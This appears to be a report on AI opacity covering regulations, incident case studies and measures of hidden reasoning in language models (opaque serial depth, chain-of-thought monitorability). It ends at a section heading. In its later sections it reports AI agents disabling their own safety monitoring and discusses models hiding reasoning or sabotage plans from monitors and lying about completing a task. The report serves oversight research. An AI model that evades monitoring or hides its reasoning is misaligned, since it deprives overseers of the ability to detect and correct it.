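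US regulators took a similar approach in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance to banks. It called for informed people other than a model's developers to challenge its assumptions, and for more rigorous checks of more complex and important models. Customers have separate rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later amendments, which entitle a person refused credit to specific reasons, whether an algorithm or a loan officer made the decision. This matches Robbins's view that the need for reasons comes from the decision and not from the use of AI.

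### Clinical software that doctors can check

US medical device law addresses opacity more directly. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

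Two dosing tools that could do equal harm can face very different rules. A tool may not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale if a doctor can follow its reasoning from the patient's data and published evidence, but the FDA can regulate it as a device if it gives the same dose on a basis the doctor cannot examine. Developers are not required to make the tool interpretable here, but doing so can free them from other duties, such as proving to the FDA that it is safe and effective.

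The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended that developers describe their algorithm's logic, data and testing in plain language. It also recommended telling the doctor about missing or unexpected inputs, which would be useful in the capecitabine case. The guidance placed software for time-critical decisions outside the exemption, partly because people in a hurry tend to rely too much on software.

The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The agency now generally does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The earlier guidance gave developers a reason to offer doctors several options. A single recommendation is closer to the final decision, and Buijsman thinks people should avoid that kind of output in high-risk settings.

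The exemption assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will do so and will notice if it is wrong. The maze and apartment experiments suggest that this depends on how easy the recommendation is to check. A doctor could have access to every step of a tool's calculation and still miss an error, and the FDA would never have tested the tool.

### Explanations for pilots and engineers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they take over from people. A Level 1 system assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as a team, and Level 3 acts with little or no supervision. A 2024 EASA concept paper covers the first two levels. Its objectives depend on both the system's level and how critical the system's function is to safety.

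The concept paper also distinguishes explanations by who needs them. Engineers and certification staff need to understand a system well enough to approve it, and accident investigators need enough recorded data to work out what happened. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information they can use during a flight, so it must arrive in time and contain no more detail than they can take in.

More automation could change who needs an explanation rather than just increasing the need. A pilot choosing between options from a Level 1 system can use an explanation immediately. If a Level 3 system acts before anyone can intervene, an explanation given at that moment can't prevent an error, so the engineers who approve the system have to understand it better beforehand. The concept paper is not binding. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal to turn the paper's approach into formal specifications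 and guidance.

### Where the rules draw their lines

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers it | What people can learn | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | A regulated product or a listed use | How to interpret, use and oversee the system | The organisation using it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
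| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk use | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Unclear until the high-risk rules apply |
| GDPR | A fully automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person affected | In force |
| Canadian directive | A federal decision about a person, with individual reasons from Level II | How the system works, or the reasons for a refusal | The public, or the person affected | In force, amended in June 2025 |
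| Guideline E-23 | A financial model whose risk is not negligible | As much as the model's purpose and impact require | Reviewers, users and others | Applies from May 2027 |
| US exemption for clinical software | Advice to health professionals | The basis for a recommendation | The health professional | In force, with new guidance since January 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | The system's level and how critical its function is | Enough to approve, investigate or operate the system | Engineers, investigators, pilots and controllers | Not binding |

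Most duties that protect the person affected begin at a threshold and then stay the same, as under the GDPR and Canada's duty to give individual reasons. Requirements for experts and users rise more gradually, as in the proportionate oversight of the EU AI Act's Article 14, the ratings of Guideline E-23 and the objectives of the EASA concept paper. A threshold is easier for a court to apply and for an ordinary person to invoke. An institution with trained staff can make finer distinctions, but it can also make them in its own favour.

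The rules also treat opacity differently. Under Article 6, opacity plays no part in whether a system is high-risk, and under the GDPR, complexity does not excuse a failure to explain a decision. In Canada, opacity adds a few points to a system's score. Only the US exemption makes opacity decisive. An opaque system loses the exemption and is regulated as a device, which may lead to more testing instead of a better explanation. If London is right that good evidence can replace understanding in medicine, that result is reasonable.

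The law sometimes requires explanations even for low-risk systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. This generally applies to sites where the public shares videos but not to services that stream their own catalogue of films, although a bad recommendation may harm a viewer equally little on either. The distinction makes more sense if the concern is how recommendations affect society as a whole, which no single viewer could notice.

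Nearly all of these duties concern what information an organisation provides. The organisation can usually comply without measuring whether that information helps anyone catch more errors, so a hospital that wanted to know would have to run its own experiment.

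## Incidents: which faults opacity hid and how they were found

Faults in real systems show the harm opacity can do more directly than laws or experiments do. For each fault, it helps to ask what went wrong, whether opacity hid it, what revealed it, and whether an explanation would have changed the result.

Researchers found some of these faults by inspection (studying a model's rules or the parts of the input it relies on) and others by outcome testing (comparing a model's outputs with what happened to people). One fault became widely known only after two planes crashed. The best-documented cases date from the mid-1990s to 2021. They are useful mainly as evidence of how people find faults, and provide little evidence of how accurate today's models are.

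### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

The neural network in London's most difficult case was never used on patients. It came from a mid-1990s project that tried to identify pneumonia patients who were unlikely to die, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that nobody saw the asthma fault in the network itself.

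On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, and logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, had 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The team also tried a method that produced readable rules, one of which treated asthma as protective. This was a side effect of the intensive care that patients with asthma had received, and the team concluded that the networks must have learned the same pattern.

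The team could have repaired that fault, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead because they could read and correct its weights.

A readable model exposed this fault before it could harm anyone. An opaque model would have hidden it, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it. This is the clearest case in which understanding a model changed what people did with it.

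Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each factor and a few combinations of two factors. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, which closed most of the gap to the neural networks on that data. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they could not confirm this by inspecting the model and would have had to investigate further.

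The researchers noticed these patterns because they contradicted medical knowledge. They could have missed a false pattern that looked sensible. They also couldn't determine the right weight for asthma from the data, since few of the patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Doctors would have to supply that weight from their own knowledge.

Caruana (2022), like London, treats the pattern as a fault only for some uses. A model that has learned the pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A useful explanation would therefore have to include the question the model answers as well as the factors it uses.

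### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Chest X-ray models can score well by recognising where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from two US hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A neural network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have achieved an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

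A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. To test their suspicion, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the two hospitals' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on those from the two hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, it scored higher on the two hospitals' images but not on Indiana's.

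Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their models could accurately detect the disease from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar models to find out what they relied on. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones from a single US hospital. The models could therefore treat any consistent difference between the two sources as a sign of COVID-19.

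The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere. Saliency maps suggested why, as they often highlighted left and right side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. These maps are post hoc explanations and can be wrong, so DeGrave and colleagues checked them by swapping markers between images. In one image of a patient without COVID-19, the new marker raised the model's odds of the disease about a millionfold. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

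DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. They argue that testing at other hospitals isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, it could pass the test partly by recognising men. That is a good reason to inspect models as well as test them. But in both X-ray studies, testing at other hospitals was enough to reveal a problem, and inspection was most useful for finding the cause.

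An explanation would probably have helped the developers, who could have covered the markers or collected better images. It might have helped doctors less, since similar explanations did little to protect the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues.

Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before anyone trusts a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models each built to detect one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a public COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

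### A care programme that measured cost instead of need

Many US health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The product automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

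The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. The software did not use race as an input, so a list of its inputs would have suggested that it was not racially biased.

Outcome testing exposed the fault only because Obermeyer and colleagues tested the scores against patients' health as well as their later costs. Judged by cost, the software looked almost unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated this product and nine others by how accurately they predicted cost, which repeated the developer's mistake of treating cost as a measure of health need.

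Outside researchers can document unequal results, but they usually have to guess the cause because companies don't reveal their data or what their models are trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to both, so they could train new models to predict different things and compare the results. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness.

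A doctor who saw which diagnoses and bills had raised one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect bias. A plain statement that the score predicted cost would have been more useful to a hospital choosing the software. Even that statement might not have been enough, since the developer knew what the software predicted and much of the industry considered cost a sensible thing to predict.

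Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors saw information from patients' records and made many of the enrolment decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the programme had instead chosen patients at random within each band of scores, taking as many from each band as actually enrolled, 18.3% would have been Black. The difference could easily be due to chance.

### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

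In 2018, Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, released a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that they need to treat quickly. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers who tested the model on the university's own patients found 0.63 and published the results in 2021.

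*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US government health institute NHLBI, gives the numbers behind that score. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) in 38,455 hospital stays. Even so, it produced alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. It also added little to doctors' own judgement, identifying only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

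Two of Epic's choices help explain the gap. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill for it in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors were already recognising. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning is of little use by then.

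Commercial secrecy made the model opaque. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression, the same general method that the pneumonia team chose because they could read the resulting model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* adds that its weights were fixed, so Epic could have published them as a list.

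Such a list would have included antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues note the model used as a predictor. A doctor who saw that might have asked whether the alerts merely followed other doctors' suspicions. But the weights would not have shown the problem with billing codes, and hospitals could learn that the model missed two-thirds of cases only by testing it against patient outcomes.

Epic released a new version in 2022, after the fault was found, but according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

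### Flight software that pilots didn't know about

Boeing's MCAS used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later killed 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single failed sensor triggered MCAS by mistake, and it pushed the nose down repeatedly.

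The opacity was deliberate. AirInsight quotes a finding by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated the crashes, that Boeing asked regulators in 2016 to let it remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing made the request within hours of the regulators approving a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, and they agreed. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes an earlier Boeing email warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification and training.

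In 2015, a Boeing employee who represented the regulator's interests asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing still delivered the plane with MCAS dependent on one sensor. People inside the company could see the weakness but did not act on it, so understanding the system was not enough to get it fixed.

Knowing about MCAS would have improved the pilots' chances, but those chances might still have been poor. Business Jet Traveler reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. The second crash happened even though Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first. A warning that the plane's sensors disagreed might have been more useful than a description of the software, but it did not work on about 80% of the fleet.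 The surest remedy was to change the design so that one faulty sensor could not trigger the system.

MCAS also complicates Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for well-validated systems. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX in 2017, but certification can replace understanding the system only if the certifiers know what to test.

### Inspection compared with outcome testing

| Case | Main source of opacity | What revealed the fault | Who could have used an explanation |
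|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and asthma | Complexity | Inspection of a readable model | Developers |
| Chest X-rays | Complexity | Tests at other hospitals, then inspection | Developers |
| Care programme | Secrecy | Tests against health records | Hospitals buying the software |
| Sepsis alerts | Secrecy | Tests against a better definition of sepsis | Hospitals buying the software |
| MCAS | Secrecy | Two crashes | Regulators and pilots |

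Inspection works best when past outcomes contain the same distortion as the model. A test on past patients would have confirmed the dangerous rule about asthma, because asthma patients really had died less often. Outcome testing is most useful when a model's reasoning looks sensible, as predicting cost did until researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

Inspection can also happen earlier than testing. The pneumonia team found the fault before using a model on patients, whereas the tests of the care and sepsis software came after health systems had adopted it widely. That delay was partly a choice, because hospitals could have run such tests on old records before they switched the software on. But inspection doesn't measure how much harm a fault does, so a hospital that finds a suspicious weight for antibiotics still can't tell from it how many cases the model will miss.

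The two methods work best together. DeGrave and colleagues found a problem through a test, used saliency maps to identify a possible cause, and checked it with altered images. Obermeyer and colleagues traced unequal results to the choice of cost as the prediction target, then trained new models to see whether a different target would help.

In three of the five cases, the main obstacle was a company withholding information, not a system that nobody could understand. All three systems could do serious harm, which supports the view that high stakes call for openness. But the remedy was disclosure, which a law or a purchasing contract can require without any advance in explaining neural networks.

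### Faults without a known cause

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had acted against its safety monitoring and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Zorz (2026) also describes the reason as unknown in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

When engineers don't know what caused a fault, it is hard to tell whether they have fixed it. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, and engineers retrain it to fix the problem. Even if the retraining did nothing, the next 10,000 tasks would pass without a fault about 37% of the time. The engineers would need about 30,000 tasks without a fault to reduce that chance to 5%, and the tasks would have to resemble real use. If they knew the cause, they could check directly whether the retraining had removed it.

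People who know the cause of a fault also know where else to look. Once the pneumonia team knew that intensive care explained the asthma pattern, they could ask which other patients had received special treatment. Engineers who don't know the cause may stop the behaviour they have seen but leave its source in place, where it can produce a different one. They can still take precautions, such as limiting the system's access, but these protect only against the actions they cover.

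Epic's newer sepsis model is a less dramatic example. Wong and colleagues tested it at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Catching 60% of sepsis cases would have required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients.

The researchers suggest several reasons, including sicker patients at specialist hospitals and differences in how quickly staff run blood tests, but they could not separate the effects of these in their study. They sensibly advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients. But a hospital that doesn't know why the model works well there can't tell which changes would make it stop working, so it has to keep testing.

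### What case reports leave out

These cases became well known partly because they support an argument. Caruana and colleagues used the asthma case to introduce a readable kind of model, and DeGrave and colleagues used theirs to argue for explainable AI. The cases therefore can't show how often inspection or testing succeeds. They also exclude every fault that nobody has found, and those are the most important ones if opacity does its worst damage by keeping faults hidden.

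The incidents also don't show that readable systems would have done better. Readable systems can have long-lived faults too, as the kidney function estimates in the Calvert formula show.

The two Epic models come closest to a comparison of a simpler and a more complex model. The newer one combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than a list of weights, yet Wong and colleagues found that it beat the original on every measure at all four health systems. But Epic had also adopted a better definition of sepsis and retrained the model on each hospital's patients, so the added complexity may not explain the improvement. Both models were proprietary. A fair comparison would give similar hospitals either a readable or an opaque tool for the same job, then count the serious faults in each tool and measure how long staff took to find them.

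## Measuring opacity in large language models

A rule that requires more interpretability from more opaque systems needs a way to measure opacity. Canada's impact assessment relies on officials to say whether an algorithm is hard to explain, and they may not know. For large language models, researchers have tried two approaches. One is to calculate from a model's design how much hidden reasoning it could do. The other is to test how much an observer learns from the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before it answers.

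### Why a model has to write out long reasoning

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26. Each layer can use results from lower layers, for the current token and earlier ones, but not from higher layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token with the rest of the text.

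*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. If a problem takes 200 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and the model's stack of layers can do only 50 in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results at least three times. Working in parallel doesn't remove this limit. In one pass, a model could compare a patient's record with hundreds of drug warnings, because no comparison depends on another, but it could not follow a chain of hundreds of deductions.

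Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable because a future model might lose it, for example if its developer rewarded shorter reasoning. They put more hope in tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Sabotage that avoids detection probably takes a lot of planning, so some of the plan should appear in the text. But they accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model might write out only the harmless part and do the rest in its layers.

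### Opaque serial depth

Saying that a stack has "room for 50 steps" requires a definition of a step. Layers are a poor unit, because engineers disagree about what counts as one and some kinds do much more computation than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more precise measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of step-by-step computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step people can read.

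The definition uses circuits, an idea from the theory of computation. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Many circuits can compute the same thing, so the depth of a model is that of the shallowest one:

depth = the minimum, over all circuits of reasonable size, of the longest path in the circuit

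The size limit rules out a huge table listing every possible input and its answer. Such a table could be shallow, but its depth would not indicate how much reasoning the model does.

Nobody can usually find the shallowest circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the model's actual design:

1. Mark the points in the calculation that people can read, normally the tokens.
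2. From each of these points, trace every path through the calculation until it reaches another readable point.
3. Count one step for each simple operation on a path. Count a sum of *n* numbers as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add many pairs at once. Eight numbers, for instance, take three steps.
4. Take the longest path.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

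| Layer | Operations on the longest path | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), apply ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply four values by weights (1), add the four products (2), apply ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply four values by weights (1), add the four products (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

If both hidden layers had eight units, the network would have 80 weights instead of 24, but its depth would rise only from 9 to 11, because each of the two sums would take one more step. A third hidden layer of four units would add four steps. Depth therefore depends much more on how many operations follow one another than on the network's size.

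The same pattern appears in Google's Gemma 3 models, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues treated only the input and output tokens as readable.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length affects the bound even less. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text's length adds eight steps.

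The exact figures mean little by themselves because they depend on the method of calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does the calculation in seconds, instead of several hours by hand, and it gives 5,728 for the 1B model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, lower the bound to 1,954, partly by letting one step combine several operations. Under a limit of 5,000, the same model would fail by the first method and pass by the second. Ratios are more useful, provided both numbers come from the same method, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

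Depth also includes trivial steps. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, two routines in each of 61 layers repeatedly rescale a set of 16 numbers, adding 12,200 steps to the model's depth. The routines contain nothing the model has learned, so a plan could hardly be hidden in them. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

### Designs that allow more hidden reasoning

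Brown-Cohen and colleagues also work out how depth grows in other designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and *K* the number of reasoning steps before the answer.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
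| Reasoning in hidden states | *K* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

A recurrent network passes internal values directly from one token to the next, so with 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, a path could run through 32,794 stages instead of 26. This is less worrying for some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, which has a mathematically equivalent form that processes the tokens in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba's depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's.

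Reasoning in hidden states removes the written step. COCONUT, a design from Meta, feeds the last layer's internal state back into the first layer. If it did this 1,000 times before answering, its depth would be 1,000 times that of a single pass. For a model like Gemma 3 1B, that would raise the bound on depth to about 4.5 million. A looped transformer is a milder case that repeats its layers a set number of times before each token, so 60 layers run twice give about the same depth as 120 layers run once.

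Memory kept between conversations can add hidden steps to a model's computation. Notes in plain words add no depth, because people can read them. But if the model stores internal values, then later reads them, computes with them and stores the result, hidden steps can accumulate for as long as people use the model.

### Deciding what counts as readable

All these figures depend on which points someone marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of "readable". They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a given point. They also suggest checking whether training mainly pushed what appears there to resemble human language, or mainly rewarded it for something else, such as solving hard problems.

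DiffusionGemma, a 2026 Google DeepMind model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. People can read the draft but not the numbers.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates the model's depth both ways. If the blends are unreadable, the longest hidden path runs through all 48 rounds and the bound is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If the blends are readable, the path ends after one round and the bound is 23,571, 1.1 times Gemma 4's. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the higher bound would normally be about a third as large.

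To find out which figure was fairer, Engels and colleagues removed tokens with a probability below 3% from the blends. The model still did just as well on coding, mathematics and science tests. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a token in the final text at the same position or within ten places of it. The blends therefore seem to be mostly guesses at the final text.

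That supports the lower figure, though not conclusively. "Resembled" meant being among the 50 nearest tokens in meaning, so across 21 positions about a thousand tokens could count as a match. Engels and colleagues also found reasoning that someone reading only the final text would miss. They asked the model to continue a number sequence and to replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it.

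People can read an intermediate step without understanding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a draft that gives the answer as 8, followed by one that gives 7. A reader can see that the answer changed but can't tell why from the drafts.

### Judging depth before training

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Redwood Research, want a version that leaves less to judgement. Their measure counts a point as readable only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

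- The model began by learning to produce material that people understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Virtually every token it can produce there got its meaning from that early training.
- Nobody has since changed the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data, such as a code for its internal states.

Under these rules, DiffusionGemma has high depth because the blends are not tokens from its early training. Engels and colleagues probably describe this model better, but they warn that their result depends on how Google trained it, and that a similar model with different training could be much harder to read. The stricter answer is safer for a rule that also has to cover models nobody has built yet.

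The main advantage of the natural-language-rooted version is that a developer can work out the depth before training begins, from the design, the training plan and the intended use. The experiments by Engels and colleagues needed a finished model, and by then a company has already paid for it and has a strong reason to release it.

The drawback is that ordinary later training never changes the score. If a model's written reasoning gradually turned into gibberish, its depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a rule requiring clear English would encourage companies to train the reasoning to look clear, which could make it less honest. As a result, low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. OpenAI puts the depth of GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier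 models, for reasons that remain unclear.

The measure is better at detecting a change of design. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if this continues and developers keep increasing computing power fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three or four years. A switch to reasoning in hidden states could multiply depth by hundreds or thousands at once, which would stand out despite the uncertainty about exact figures.

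### Testing what the written reasoning reveals

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. OpenAI researchers published a set of tests for it in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and Engels and colleagues adapted the public ones for DiffusionGemma. The observer, or monitor, is usually another language model. There are three kinds of test:

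- **Intervention tests** change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answers, the monitor has to detect its influence in the reasoning.
- **Process tests** set problems that people can solve only in certain known ways, such as by using a particular theorem. The monitor looks for one of those ways in the reasoning.
- **Outcome-property tests** look for signs of a particular kind of behaviour. In one, the model has to answer a question about a chart after the testers have removed the image, and the monitor has to tell whether it lied about completing the task.

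The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72, while one that flagged everything would score zero.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, which fits the 1.1 figure better than the 28.6 figure. But six of the 12 question sets allowed no comparison. In five of them, at least one of the models barely reacted to the change in the prompt. In the sixth, the only outcome-property set, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect. DiffusionGemma also spread its reasoning over many blocks, and it writes each block as ordinary text before starting the next, so the tests reveal little about what it can hide within a single block.

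Intervention tests most directly address the worry that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the real cause of its answer. A model might copy a dose from an old note in a patient's file and then write out a textbook calculation that happens to give the same number. If testers had planted the note, they could see that it changed the answer and that the reasoning never mentioned it. They can't test for influences they haven't thought of.

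Testers can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and see whether the model still reaches its answer. If its performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the words' ordinary meaning. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that unfamiliar wording can by itself hurt performance.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains every step needed for the answer. Neither rating measures whether the reasoning agrees with the answer, so a model that calculates one dose clearly and completely but recommends another could still score well.

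Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two studies that put monitoring to a harder test. The studies used tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning, then tried to get the models to hide that reasoning from a monitor. The models struggled to do so. This is some of the best evidence that when a model has to write out its reasoning, the reasoning is usually readable, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that a model with enough special training would eventually manage to hide it.

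Tests of monitorability and calculations of depth can also diverge over time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as models get better at predicting text, they also get better at reasoning without writing anything down. Two models with the same depth can therefore differ in how much reasoning they do without writing it down, because one makes better use of the same number of steps. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, similarly reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

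### Harm that needs no hidden reasoning

Neither approach measures risk. A language model has the same depth whether someone asks it to write a comedy or calculate a chemotherapy dose, and a monitorability score doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the potential harm from an AI agent grows with the stakes of its task and with how much access it has, and both depend on the people who deploy it. A hospital would have to assess stakes and access separately from the model's opacity.

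Depth is also a poor guide to harm that takes little reasoning. In a single pass through its layers, a model could recommend the standard dose of capecitabine to a patient who lacks DPD, and the dose would be just as dangerous whether the model's depth was 4,490 or 4.5 million. Depth would matter more for an agent that could alter prescriptions across a hospital, because altering them secretly for months would take planning. If the agent had to write its plans down, a monitor would have a chance to read them.

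## When AI developers treat opacity as a safety concern

Some of the strongest warnings about opacity come from the companies that build opaque models. They argue that while a model is too weak to cause grave harm, developers can show it is safe by testing its abilities. Once it could cause such harm, its safety depends on how it behaves, and developers need evidence about why it behaves well.

### When tests of ability stop being enough

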